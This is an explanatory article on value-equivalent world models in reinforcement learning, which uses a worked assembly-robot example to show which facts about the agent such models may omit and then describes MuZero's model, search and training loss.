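# Value-Equivalent World Models and What They Leave Out About the Agent

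## What is a value-equivalent model, and what could it know about the agent?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, a value-equivalent model is a learned model of an environment that leads to the same estimates of future reward as the real environment would, for a chosen set of ways of behaving. The model may be wrong about everything else. Researchers build such models because an agent that plans ahead needs to know how good its options are, and can often do without an accurate representation of its surroundings. The best-known example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules.

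A value-equivalent model covers only the environment, which is defined mathematically as separate from the agent. It is therefore not obvious what the model would hold about the agent. Yet an agent's hardware, habits and failings all affect how much reward it collects, so a model with accurate values would seem to have to account for them.

### A robot that can rush

The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. For example, the agent might be a robot that assembles parts at a work station. At every step the agent receives the current *state*, a description of the situation, which for this robot is just whether its arm is sound or damaged. It then chooses an *action*, either working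 carefully or rushing. One step later the environment returns the next state and a *reward*, a single number that is higher the more parts the robot finished. Rushing finishes more parts but occasionally damages the arm, and a robot with a damaged arm finishes few parts at any speed.

The state has to meet one condition, the Markov property, which requires it to include everything about the past that affects the future. A designer who left the arm's condition out of this robot's state would have specified the problem incorrectly.

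A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always rush" is a policy, and so is "work carefully while the arm is sound". A *discount* factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The *value function* of a policy then gives, for each state s, the expected discounted sum of future rewards for an agent that starts there and follows that policy:

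v(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy.

We can compute the values without summing the infinite series by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the *Bellman update*. Each update sets a state's value to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over actions and outcomes. With enough repetitions, the values converge on the true value function. For example, suppose the policy is "always rush" and the initial guess is zero everywhere. After one update, each state is worth only its immediate reward, so a sound arm looks excellent. The second update includes the chance that the next state is a damaged arm, which brings little reward, and later updates include the effects of damage further in the future.

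The update needs the environment's rewards and transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have at the start. Model-free methods instead estimate values directly from experience. Model-based methods first learn a *world model*, which predicts the reward and next state from a state and an action, and then plan with it, either by running Bellman updates on the model or by simulating sequences of actions. The robot can use its model to estimate what a week of rushing would do to its arm without damaging the arm. People now also use the term for other things, including video generators and learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the core sense of a state-transition predictor and judges a world model by the quality of the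 decisions it makes possible.

### What to ask of the model

Suppose the robot sees its bench through a camera. The common way to train a world model is to have it predict the next observation and to adjust it whenever it gave a low probability to what the camera then showed. Such a model has to learn the flicker of the lamps, the colours of the bins and the colleague who walks past in the background, because training penalises mistakes about these as well as mistakes about the arm. The alternative is to train the model only on the quantities planning uses, which are rewards and values. This training doesn't penalise mistakes about the lamps, because the lamps don't affect any policy's rewards.

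The extra detail does harm mainly because networks have limited capacity, and whatever part of a network models lamps is unavailable for modeling arms. The position paper *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a globally accurate model is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that it is unachievable with finite capacity.

The idea took shape over about four years. In *The Predictron*, Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) built a network that rolls an abstract internal state forward and is trained only to predict value accurately. They noted that in a game, such a model could track enemies' positions and ignore their shapes and colours. The Predictron did not model actions, so it could evaluate a course of events but not choose one. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) took a theoretical approach in *Value-Aware Loss Function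 for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They called it "an overkill" to fit the environment's probabilities with a loss that ignores the decision problem, and proposed one that takes the structure of the value function into account. Oh, Singh and Lee (2017) added actions in *Value Prediction Network*, on the premise that planning requires only the rewards and values of future states. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, which also predicts the agent's own choice of move. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, at board games without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. The paper already used the phrase "value equivalence". Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made it a formal principle in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, under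 which two models are equivalent if they yield the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions.

Grimm and colleagues also supported the capacity argument with a proof and an experiment. They proved that maximum likelihood, the usual criterion, may pick a different model even when the available models include one that is exactly right for the chosen policies and functions. Maximum likelihood picks the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, so it compromises across all policies and functions, including those the planner will never use. In the experiment, they collected data with a random policy, learned one model by maximum likelihood and another by value equivalence, derived a policy from each, and ran both policies in the real environment. They used small standard tasks (moving through four rooms, catching a falling object, balancing a pole on a cart)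 and varied how much the models could represent. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and when the targets were true value functions, the advantage was largest for the most restricted models. The link to larger systems is looser, since Grimm and colleagues only conjecture that the principle captures the essential idea behind MuZero and its predecessors.

A model that captures only what it needs to predict one set of values may be useless for another. Silver and colleagues wrote that an ideal model would generalise to many prediction tasks instead of overfitting to one, so they trained the Predictron on 280 value functions at once in a simulated game of pool. These covered 56 events, such as a given ball entering a given pocket or hitting another ball, at five discount factors each. Every added value function requires the model to capture a little more of what happens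 on the table.

Researchers have since applied the same approach to agents built on language models. The model in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) is for agents that write machine-learning programs, and it predicts an action's reward before the agent runs it.

### Where the agent stops

A world model predicts the environment, so what it could contain about the agent depends on where the boundary between the two is drawn. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors, linkages and sensors and a person's muscles and skeleton. In one of the chapter's examples, the entire state of a can-collecting robot is its battery charge, high or low. Searching for cans earns reward and drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, the robot incurs a penalty and waits for rescue.

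The assembly robot's arm is therefore part of its environment, and a model of that environment can include it. We can call any part of the world's state that describes the agent itself a *self-variable*.

The parts that decide remain inside the line. They are the policy, the parameters (the numerical weights of the network that computes the policy), and the procedure that changes those weights as the agent learns. In the usual set-up, none of these is a state variable. The policy is fixed before the sum in the value formula begins, so the formula gives the value of always rushing or always taking care, but has no term for a robot that rushes on Monday and has learned to take care by Thursday.

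Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, calls this type of set-up Cartesian, meaning that sensory information comes in, motor outputs go out, and nothing else crosses the boundary. His examples of events that violate the boundary are a person eating a psychedelic mushroom, which alters the computations they think with, and an agent dropping an anvil on its own head. In the case of the assembly robot, the formalism can represent an anvil landing on the arm as a change in a state variable, but it cannot represent one landing on the computer that runs the policy.

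Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that an agent cleanly separated from its environment doesn't need to reason about itself or its internal parts, whereas an agent embedded in the world must treat itself as one more physical system, with parts that can change and work against each other. The separation also breaks down when the environment contains other agents of the same kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that is optimal over a very broad class of computable environments. An environment that contains another AIXI falls outside that class, so guarantees that assume the true environment is in the class no longer apply.

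The boundary between agent and environment is still a design choice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows for states that are "entirely mental", such as being unsure where an object is, and the boundary follows from the designer's selection of states, actions and rewards. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the same problem can be formulated in several ways, often because a pre-processing step can go on either side of the boundary, and that the value functions depend on the choice. A designer who wanted a model to cover the robot's weights could include them in the state, though designers ordinarily leave them out.

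### Four kinds of fact about the agent

The facts that a model might hold about its agent differ in how they could reach it.

The agent's physical condition and resources, such as damage, wear, stored energy and time left, are the easiest facts about the agent for the model to learn. Sensors can measure these directly, or the model can infer them from their effects, as when an arm takes longer to lift the same part. They affect value almost by definition, since a damaged agent will be less able to maximise its utility (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, 2014). In one task from Oh and colleagues, the agent must collect as many goals as it can within a time limit, which it receives as an input, and the network's plan with 20 steps left differs from its plan with 12. But the model can't learn about a condition that never varies in its training data. Zhu assumes a fixed body "for simplicity",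 and suggests an extra variable for cases where agents have different bodies.

The agent's future behaviour is harder for a model to learn because no current observation contains it, though the model could pick up habits from the record of past actions. Value depends heavily on what the agent will do, since an undamaged arm is worth more to a robot that will look after it. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a study of a language-model agent in two text environments, notes that the value of the same next state can change as the policy improves. In that system, the world model learns which changes an action produces, and a separate network, the critic, relates those changes to success. The value estimates may therefore contain information about future behaviour that is absent from the world model's predictions.

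It is harder still for the model to learn about the agent's parameters and how they change. A robot's camera does not show its weights. Learning leaves an indirect trace when the robot acts differently in the same state in June than it did in March, but an observer could attribute the difference to chance or to an unrecorded change at the bench. Unless a designer gives the model the weights as an input, the values it must match refer only to the behaviour that the weights produce, not to the weights themselves.

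The agent's weaknesses include systematic errors and openings that someone else could exploit. Suppose the robot's vision misjudges shiny parts, so it drops them. This weakness affects the model only through low rewards after shiny parts, and only if shiny parts appear in the data. Even then, the model may represent the parts as the cause of the low rewards rather than the robot's vision, because both explanations give the same values as long as the vision stays the same. They give different values once an engineer repairs the camera or a different robot takes over the station.

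Something similar can happen with the other kinds of fact. A model may get every value right while representing a fact about the agent only as a property of the bench or the parts, or not representing it at all. Which of these facts would a value-equivalent model come to represent as facts about the agent, and what would make it do so? The cause might be rewards that depend on the fact, a set of policies whose values the model cannot get right without it, an extra training target that explicitly includes it, or a requirement to perform well on so many tasks that no model could meet it without representing the agent.

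## What may a value-equivalent model leave out?

The answer depends on what the model has to match. Grimm and colleagues defined value equivalence strictly in 2020 and more loosely in 2021. Under both definitions, the model can omit a fact about the agent for reasons that have little to do with how important the fact is.

### Matching Bellman updates

For a policy π and any guess v at the values, the Bellman update gives each state s the new value

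T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here A is the action the policy picks in s, r(s, A) is the expected reward for that action, and S′ is the next state. A model has rewards and transition probabilities of its own, and the same formula applied to those gives the model's update, T̃_π v. In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues define a model as value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

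T̃_π v = T_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in V.

A function can assign any numbers to states. The definition includes functions that aren't true value functions because the planner's intermediate value estimates must also be updated correctly.

The assembly robot shows how the choice of functions in V affects what a model may leave out. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the robot's arm is either sound or damaged and the discount γ is 0.9. With a sound arm, careful work gives a reward of 1, and rushing gives 2 but always damages the arm. With a damaged arm, every action gives 0. Now suppose a model has the correct rewards but predicts that rushing causes damage with probability q. The environment's update for rushing is 2 + 0.9·v(damaged), and the model's is 2 + 0.9·[(1 − q)·v(sound) + q·v(damaged)]. The two are equal only if q is 1 or v(sound) = v(damaged).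 So if every function in V gives both conditions the same value, the model may predict any probability of damage, including zero. The model has to predict the true probability, 1, as soon as V includes a function that gives them different values.

Each pairing of a policy in Π with a function in V gives one equation per state that the model must satisfy. Enlarging either set never removes an equation, so the class of admissible models can only shrink or stay the same. The true environment satisfies every equation, so it stays in the class if the agent can represent it. Once Π contains all policies and V all functions, only the true environment is left, and an agent that cannot represent it has no admissible model.

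Adding functions or policies to the set a model must match doesn't always constrain the model further. If the model already has the right rewards, matching the environment on two functions also means matching it on every weighted sum of them. Policies combine in a similar way, state by state, so a model that matches the environment for "always careful" and "always rush" also matches it for every policy that mixes the two actions. Matching it for one constant policy per action is therefore enough to cover all policies.

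Grimm and colleagues also calculate how quickly the freedom disappears. They take the rewards as known, so a model of an environment with |S| states and |A| actions is just a table of transition probabilities with |S|·|S|·|A| entries. Suppose Π holds m policies such that, in every state, no policy's action probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', and V holds k functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Each combination of a policy, a function and a state gives one linear equation on the table, which makes m·k·|S| equations. Subtracting these from the number of entries bounds the dimension of what remains, which is roughly the number of entries the model can still choose freely:

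dimension ≤ |S|(|S||A| − mk)

The bound is zero when m = |A| and k = |S|, and the model must then be exactly right. These are the largest possible values of m and k, because probabilities over |A| actions span at most |A| dimensions and functions on |S| states span at most |S|.

Four Rooms is a small grid task with 104 squares and four moves. A model of it has 43,264 entries, of which 42,848 are free because each row of probabilities must sum to 1. If the model must be right for one policy and all 104 independent functions, the bound on the number of free entries is still 32,448, three quarters of the table. This makes sense if the policy takes the same action everywhere, because the requirement then doesn't constrain the predictions for the other three actions. If the model must be right for four constant policies, one for each action, each new function lowers the bound by 416, and 104 functions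 bring it to zero. Similarly, if a robot's model has to be right only for the policy "always careful", its predictions of what rushing does to the arm are unconstrained, however many functions it has to match.

The agent's limits can determine the functions on which a model must match the environment. Suppose the agent can only represent values as weighted sums of fixed features of the state. Grimm and colleagues show that, for this agent, a model that matches the environment on those features is as good as any other model. For example, an agent that sorts states into clusters and gives each cluster one value cannot distinguish two models with the same transition probabilities between clusters. If a robot's value estimate put states with sound and damaged arms in the same cluster, the robot could not use a prediction of damage, and value equivalence on its features would not require one.

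Value equivalence is related to an older idea, state abstraction, which shrinks a decision problem by merging states. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) compares this to automata theory, where every finite-state machine has a unique smallest machine that recognises the same language. By analogy, it says equivalent decision problems should agree on the value functions of all policies, though the smallest equivalent problem may be hard to find, so one that is small enough may do. Bisimulation, a well-known form of state abstraction, merges states only if they have the same immediate rewards and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities. It would keep the robot's two conditions apart because careful work pays 1 in one and 0 in the other. Value equivalence can be more permissive because it depends on the chosen policies and functions, and Grimm and colleagues point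 out that it also applies where there is no natural way to group states.

In the 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues describe bisimulation as a guide to choosing a representation of the state, whereas value equivalence takes the representation as given and selects a model that uses it. If the designer left the arm's condition out of the state, value equivalence as defined here can't add it.

### Matching only the values

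The 2020 definition leaves the designer with two sets to choose. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, reduce this to one by comparing the results of many updates in a row instead of a single update. Since repeated updates converge on the policy's value function from any starting guess, the requirement on the model becomes, in the limit,

ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in Π,

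where ṽ_π is the policy's value function in the model and v_π its value function in the environment. This is proper value equivalence. There is a simple test for it, which is to take the true value function of each policy, apply the model's update for that policy once, and check that nothing moves.

The new requirement, that a model have the right value functions for the policies in Π, is weaker than requiring it to match every function for those policies, because the model can be wrong about individual steps as long as the errors cancel. Even when Π contains every policy, several different models usually meet the new requirement, whereas only one meets the 2020 definition with all policies and all functions.

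Grimm and colleagues checked this in a version of Four Rooms where each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise in a random direction. They trained sets of 120 randomly initialised models to match the results of 1, 30, 40, 50 or 60 updates, and a further set to match the value functions themselves. When the models had to match more updates, they differed more from each other after training, and a wider range of them had a best policy that did well in the real task. The researchers then took one model trained on value functions and drew the paths that the environment's best policy would take in it. Many of the paths included diagonal steps, which the real grid doesn't allow. The model still gave policies the same values as the environment, because its errors balanced out. So a model can give the right values while being wrong about something as basic as how the agent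 can move.

The extreme case is a model that only has to match the values of a single policy π. For any environment, a model in which every state leads only to itself and gives a reward of (1 − γ)·v_π(s) at every step has the right value everywhere, because the discounted sum of these rewards is exactly v_π(s). Yet the state in this model never changes. Grimm and colleagues use this construction in their proofs, for environments with one action whose states form a ring, and the same sum works for any single policy. This is a reason for caution about MuZero, because they show that, under some simplifying assumptions, its training loss is an upper bound on a proper value-equivalence loss for only one policy.

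### Why such models can still plan

Despite these errors, a planner that uses a properly value-equivalent model can find the best policy if the set Π is large enough. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model has the right values for all deterministic policies, meaning those that always take the same action in the same state, then a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment.

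To prove this, suppose a planner finds a deterministic policy that is best in the model but not in the environment. Then some other deterministic policy is worth at least as much in every state of the environment and strictly more in at least one. The model has the true values for both policies, so the other policy is also better in the model, which contradicts the assumption that the planner found the best one. This kind of planning compares policies only by their values, so it needs correct values but not correct transitions.

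Removing a single policy from the set can break the guarantee, because the model's value for that policy may then be wrong. If the missing policy is the only optimal one and the model undervalues it, the planner settles for a worse one. Overvaluing the missing policy can do as much harm. Suppose the robot's model has to give the right value for "always careful" but not for "always rush". A model in which rushing gives a reward of 2 and does no damage then satisfies the requirement, and a planner that uses it will rush. Grimm and colleagues conclude that, without further information about the environment or the agent, matching all deterministic policies is the loosest requirement of this type that guarantees optimal planning.

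In practice, no one can enforce value equivalence for every policy. Four Rooms has 4 to the power of 104 deterministic policies, and larger problems have far more. The guarantee therefore describes an ideal. Real training always leaves out some policies, and these may include the ones that would have exposed a missing fact about the agent.

Training a model on policies that randomise between actions goes beyond what the guarantee needs, and it can lead to worse plans when the model is small. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their Four Rooms models, and trained some on deterministic policies and others on policies with random choices mixed in. As capacity fell, the models trained on deterministic policies led to better plans.

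### Variables that no value depends on

Proposition 3 of Grimm and colleagues gives the clearest case in which a model may leave something out. Suppose the state splits into two parts, x and y, and for every policy in Π the value depends only on x. Then a model may give y any dynamics and remain properly value equivalent. Their proof constructs one such model for each possible setting of y. Each model has the true rewards and the true transitions for x, but sends y to that fixed setting after every step. The values are still correct because the value of the next state depends only on its x part, which the model predicts correctly. Not all of these models can meet the strict one-step requirement with all functions, since some functions depend on y.

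Grimm and colleagues have in mind things like the background of an image, and they don't discuss facts about the agent. But the proof doesn't depend on what y describes, so y could also be a self-variable. Suppose the robot runs on mains power and has a backup battery whose charge doesn't affect the reward or any other part of the state. A value-equivalent model may then represent the battery as permanently 40% full, represent its charge as jumping at random, or leave the battery out. This is true even though the battery is part of the robot's body and its sensors may detect it.

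Requiring the value to depend only on x *for every policy in Π* is a demanding condition. The policy "rush when the battery is more than half full, otherwise take care" violates it. The battery does nothing by itself, but under this policy the robot's behaviour depends on the charge, and so does its value. A model that scrambles the battery would therefore get the value of this policy wrong. If Π contains all deterministic policies, Proposition 3 no longer applies to the battery. It applies only when no policy in Π uses y to choose actions in a way that changes value.

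The planning guarantee still holds in a narrower form. If y has no effect on the rewards or on x, then some optimal policy ignores y. The proof above also works for the set of deterministic policies that ignore y, as long as the planner only searches within that set.

The choice of policies matters most for self-variables that work through behaviour. An agent's memory is a clear example if the designer counts it as part of the state. The contents of memory change the world only through a policy that reads them. If every policy in the set ignores some part of the memory, a value-equivalent model can predict anything about that part. Once the set includes a policy that acts on that part, the model has to predict it well enough to get that policy's value right.

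Other self-variables affect value under almost any policy. *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (2023) describes a toy task in which a squirrel has to reach a nut before a hawk catches it or time runs out. The state lists the positions of the squirrel, the hawk and a cloud, the hawk's direction, the wind direction in two rows and the weather. According to the paper, only the hawk's position, the hawk's direction and the squirrel's position matter for the task. A model that also includes the weather is still value equivalent, but a minimal one keeps only those three features. The squirrel's position is a self-variable, and it stays because, like the hawk's position, it affects value. A different goal might change which features are relevant.

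### How damage can turn into low pay

Damage to the robot's arm affects value, so Proposition 3 doesn't justify omitting it from a model. But proper value equivalence allows a model to omit it in some circumstances.

Suppose every episode starts with a sound arm. A robot that always works carefully earns 1 at every step, so its discounted value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A robot that always rushes does worse, because it earns 2 once and nothing afterwards, for a value of 2.

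The simplest possible model has only one state, so it cannot represent damage. If it copies the immediate rewards, careful work gives a reward of 1 at every step and rushing gives 2, so their values are 10 and 20. This *no-damage model* has the correct immediate reward for each action, but a robot that plans with it will rush and wreck its arm on the first day.

A simpler repair than adding damage to the model is to keep the single state and set the payoff for rushing to 0.2. Always rushing is then worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, which is correct, and always taking care is still worth 10. We call this the *low-payoff model*. As in the single-policy case, the payoff for rushing is (1 − γ) times the true value, which is 2 here.

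The low-payoff model also passes the formal test, which covers all states, including damaged ones. If we restore the damaged state to the model, every action there pays 0 and changes nothing, while rushing with a sound arm pays 0.2 and leaves the arm sound. The robot has four deterministic policies, one for each combination of actions across the two conditions, and the model gives the right value for all four in both conditions. By the result on deterministic policies, its best policy is also optimal in the real environment. But no action in this model leads from a sound arm to a damaged one, so a planner that starts with a sound arm never reaches the damaged state and can delete it.

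So the model represents the harm that rushing does to the robot only as a low payoff. It has no variable for damage or the arm's condition, though it still leads to sound decisions about rushing.

The low-payoff model's values differ from the true ones when the robot mixes its actions. Suppose the robot rushes with probability p at every step while its arm is sound. The true value v of this policy satisfies v = (1 − p)(1 + 0.9v) + 2p, so v = (1 + p)/(0.1 + 0.9p). The low-payoff model gives 10 − 8p.

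| Policy with a sound arm | True value | No-damage model | Low-payoff model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rush one time in ten | 5.79 | 11 | 9.2 |
| Rush half the time | 2.73 | 15 | 6 |
| Always rush | 2 | 20 | 2 |

Rushing half the time is nearly as bad as rushing all the time, and even rushing one time in ten lowers the robot's value by about two-fifths, because the arm eventually breaks and stays broken. The low-payoff model can't represent this, since it treats each rush as a separate small loss. Its values therefore fall in a straight line as rushing becomes more frequent. The same is true of every one-state model, whatever its payoffs. The true curve is convex, so a straight line that matches it at both ends is too high everywhere in between. Adding to the set any policy that sometimes rushes and sometimes doesn't therefore rules out all one-state models.

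Adding the half-and-half policy is enough to put damage back into the model. If the model uses the same two conditions as the environment and has to match all three policies, the equations have only one solution for a sound arm, in which careful work gives a reward of 1 and does no damage, and rushing gives a reward of 2 and always damages the arm.

Grimm and colleagues give a similar example with three states and two actions, where the environment and the model agree on all deterministic policies but disagree on a policy that picks actions at random. This disagreement can't happen under the 2020 definition, because a model that matches the environment for each action on a function also matches it for any mixture of those actions on that function. In the proper version, each policy is tested on its own value function, so mixing the actions changes the function as well as the policy.

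An error of this type doesn't change the best deterministic policy, but it matters if the robot can't carry out its policy perfectly. Suppose the robot tries to be careful but rushes by mistake one time in ten, and its owner could give the job to another machine worth 8. Under the low-payoff model, the robot is worth 9.2, so the owner keeps it even though its true value is 5.79. The guarantee covers a planner choosing between deterministic policies, whereas the owner's decision depends on how often the robot makes that mistake.

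The low-payoff model also works only if it is allowed to misstate rewards. The robot collects 2 the first time it rushes, so a training method that also fits each immediate reward would penalise a prediction of 0.2. With the payoff fixed at 2, the value of always rushing can equal 2 only if the next state is worth 0, which requires a second state. The count of free entries above takes the rewards as known, so it doesn't include models that hide damage by misstating rewards.

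### When the model needs a second state

In the example so far, damage happens only after the robot has made its choice and nothing can be done about it, but neither has to be true.

Suppose first that some episodes start with a damaged arm. The value is now 0 in those episodes and up to 10 in the others. A model that has to give the right value at the start of each episode must distinguish the two conditions, so one state is no longer enough. A planner still wouldn't need the distinction, because every action earns 0 with a damaged arm and careful work is as good as any other choice.

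The robot could also have a third action, repair, which gives a reward of −1 and restores the arm. With a sound arm, careful work is still best and is worth 10, while rushing once, repairing, and then working carefully is worth 2 + 0.9·8 = 9.2. With a damaged arm, repair is best and is worth −1 + 0.9·10 = 8. Planning with a one-state model gives the same action in both conditions, and any such action is poor in at least one of them. Always working carefully earns a robot with a damaged arm 0 instead of 8, and always repairing gives a discounted total of −10. The model therefore needs two states for planning as well as for accurate values.

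The repair action also rules out the low-payoff trick, at least for a model that has to match all deterministic policies. Suppose two robots both rush when sound, but when damaged, one repairs itself and the other does nothing useful. Starting from a sound arm, the first robot's policy has a value of about 5.79 and the second's has a value of 2. If rushing left the arm sound in the model, both robots would keep rushing, and no payoff for rushing could give both values. The equations again have a single solution, in which rushing has a payoff of 2 and damages the arm. The trick worked before because damage was permanent, so the model could subtract the whole future loss from the payoff for rushing. When the robot can repair the arm, the loss depends on what it does later, so no single payoff can account for it.

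A planner that only needs the best action can use a model that leaves out even more. Take a model with two states, sound and damaged, in which repair works as it should but rushing gives a reward of 0.2 and never damages the arm. Its best policy is to work carefully when sound and repair when damaged, which is correct. The model represents the robot's condition but not how the robot's own behaviour causes damage. So a network that can distinguish a damaged agent from a sound one may not predict which actions cause damage.

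The second state would have the same values if it stood for a faulty bench that repair fixes, so its values alone don't make it a representation of the robot. The example also assumes that the robot can tell which condition it is in. Without a damage sensor, it would have to try careful work, notice that the reward was 0 instead of 1, and remember it. The 2020 paper assumes that the agent already has a well-defined state, and leaves open whether value equivalence could also guide how the agent builds one from its observations.

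### Two ways to lose a self-variable

A value-equivalent model can leave out a self-variable because it has no effect on value, like the battery level of a robot on mains power. It can also leave one out because it never varies in the training data, however large its effect would be.

In the latter case, the cause is how the model is trained. In principle the model's updates should match the environment's in every state, but in practice the designer doesn't have the environment's updates and estimates them from samples. Grimm and colleagues (2020) give a loss for this purpose. For each state in the data, it averages the observed reward plus the discounted value of the observed next state, and compares that average with the model's update. A state that never appears contributes no term. If the robot always started undamaged and always worked carefully, the loss has no term for a damaged arm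 or for rushing. The no-damage model fits such data perfectly, and so does a model in which rushing is worth a thousand.

The opposite history causes the same problem. Suppose the robot's arm was damaged before its first day at the bench, and the data include no repairs. Every recorded action then has a reward of 0. A model with a single state where every action has a reward of 0 fits the data perfectly, but it represents the robot's damage as a fixed feature of the world.

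A value-equivalent model may neglect a fact that rarely varies in its training data almost as much as one that never varies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the value-aware loss of Farahmand and colleagues, which penalises the worst error over a whole class of value functions. The loss still measures each error under the distribution of states and actions in the data, so it doesn't ensure that the model learns rare facts. If one episode in a thousand starts with a damaged arm, mistakes about damage carry roughly a thousandth of the weight, and a network with limited capacity may reduce the loss more by using that capacity elsewhere.

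The data also depend on the policy that collected them, and policies change as the agent learns. Rawat reports that Voelcker and colleagues (2025) found that training a model only on value targets does nothing to keep it accurate once the policy drifts. A robot whose model learned only from careful work would have no reliable prediction the first time it rushed, which is also when the arm's condition would start to vary.

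If a model's values don't change with a self-variable, the variable may be irrelevant to returns, or its effect may never have appeared in training. Inspecting the model alone can't distinguish these cases. An experimenter can do so by changing the variable in the real environment and checking whether the returns change. Draining the backup battery would not change the robot's earnings. Disabling the arm would reduce them from 1 a step to 0, and a model that still gave a value of 10 would be wrong by 10.

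More data about the battery wouldn't lead a value-equivalent model to represent it, and leaving it out does no harm while the mains supply lasts. To make the model represent the arm's condition, the designer could start some episodes with a damaged arm and include repair among the actions. A model that left out the arm's condition could then no longer get the values right.

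## What does MuZero's model learn in practice?

MuZero trains on data from its own play, so all of the data come from policies it has followed. But the guarantee of optimal planning assumes that the model has correct values for every deterministic policy. How much this gap matters depends on how MuZero trains and uses its model, and on how well the model generalises beyond the data.

### From a screen to a move

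MuZero's model consists of three functions, all neural networks. The *representation function* turns recent observations into a *latent state*, a set of numbers that stands for the current situation. The *dynamics function* takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The *prediction function* takes a latent state, estimates its value, and assigns a probability to each action. These probabilities are called the *policy prior*.

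In Go, the representation function receives the last eight board positions. In Atari, it receives the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, because an Atari action doesn't always have a visible effect. To look five moves ahead, MuZero applies the representation function once and the dynamics function five times, without producing a picture of any future board or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues require the latent state only to support the predictions, not to match the true state of the game.

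MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one node at a time. Each *simulation* starts from the current latent state and works down the tree. At each node, it follows the action with the highest score

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value the search has found for action a, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P(a) is the policy prior for a, N(a) is how often the search has tried a at this node, N is the total for all actions, and c is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches an action that the search hasn't tried at that node, the dynamics function computes the reward and the next latent state. The prediction function then evaluates that state, and the program updates the averages along the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then picks a real action at random, favouring those the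 search tried most often.

The prior strongly affects which actions the search examines. Suppose the assembly robot plans in this way, its prior gives careful work 95% and rushing 5%, and the search keeps finding a rescaled value of 1 for careful work, while an untried action counts as 0. By the formula, the search would first try rushing after nearly 300 visits to the node, compared with five if the prior gave each action 50%. With the 50 simulations MuZero uses on Atari, the search would never try rushing under the 95/5 prior. To make such omissions less likely, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the top of the tree during training.

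### Training without a picture

To train the networks, MuZero samples a stretch of recorded play and computes a latent state from the observations at its start. It then *unrolls* the model, which means applying the dynamics function repeatedly, using the actions the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues unrolled the model for K = 5 steps. The loss compares three predictions with targets at each step:

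loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

The reward target is the reward the agent actually received. The policy target is the share of the search's visits that went to each action, so the prior learns to imitate the search. The value target in Atari is the *n-step return*, which adds up the next n real rewards and then uses the search's own value estimate for everything after them:

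u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

Here the u's are the recorded rewards, and ν is the value the search found n steps later. In board games, the target is the final result.

No term in this loss compares a prediction with the next observation. Later observations matter only indirectly, because the searches that produced the targets started from them. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that MuZero's model doesn't have to reconstruct observations, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a visually accurate model can be poor for control if it misses structure that affects reward.

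MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, reruns the search on old recordings with the latest networks to produce new policy and value targets. With 200 million frames of experience per game, it reached a median score of 731% of the human level across 57 Atari games, compared with 431% for the best earlier model-free agent in the comparison. The recorded actions and rewards don't change, so reanalysis can't teach the model what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

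The targets also depend on the model. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a theoretical study of MuZero-style learning in linear systems, points out that MuZero's planner finds the "optimal" values and actions that the model learns to predict. If the model is wrong about a course of action, the search may avoid it, in which case neither the data nor the targets will correct the error.

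### What a low loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues connected this loss to proper value equivalence, which requires a model to give each policy its true value function. They first simplified the loss by dropping the policy term, using squared errors, and treating the search's value estimates as equal to the value network's. They then compared it with the proper value-equivalence error for only the policy π that collects the data. They measured this error by running the test for proper value equivalence with K updates instead of one and checking how far the values moved.

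The derivation has three steps. The average of a squared error is at least as large as the square of the average error, so the loss on individual samples is at least the squared gap between the averages in the environment and in the model. The proper value-equivalence error is, in turn, at most a weighted sum of such gaps, namely the value network's own error, the gap in predicted value K steps ahead and the gaps in predicted rewards along the way. Finally, Grimm and colleagues assume that the value network's worst error over all states is less than g times its average error over the states that π visits. The result is

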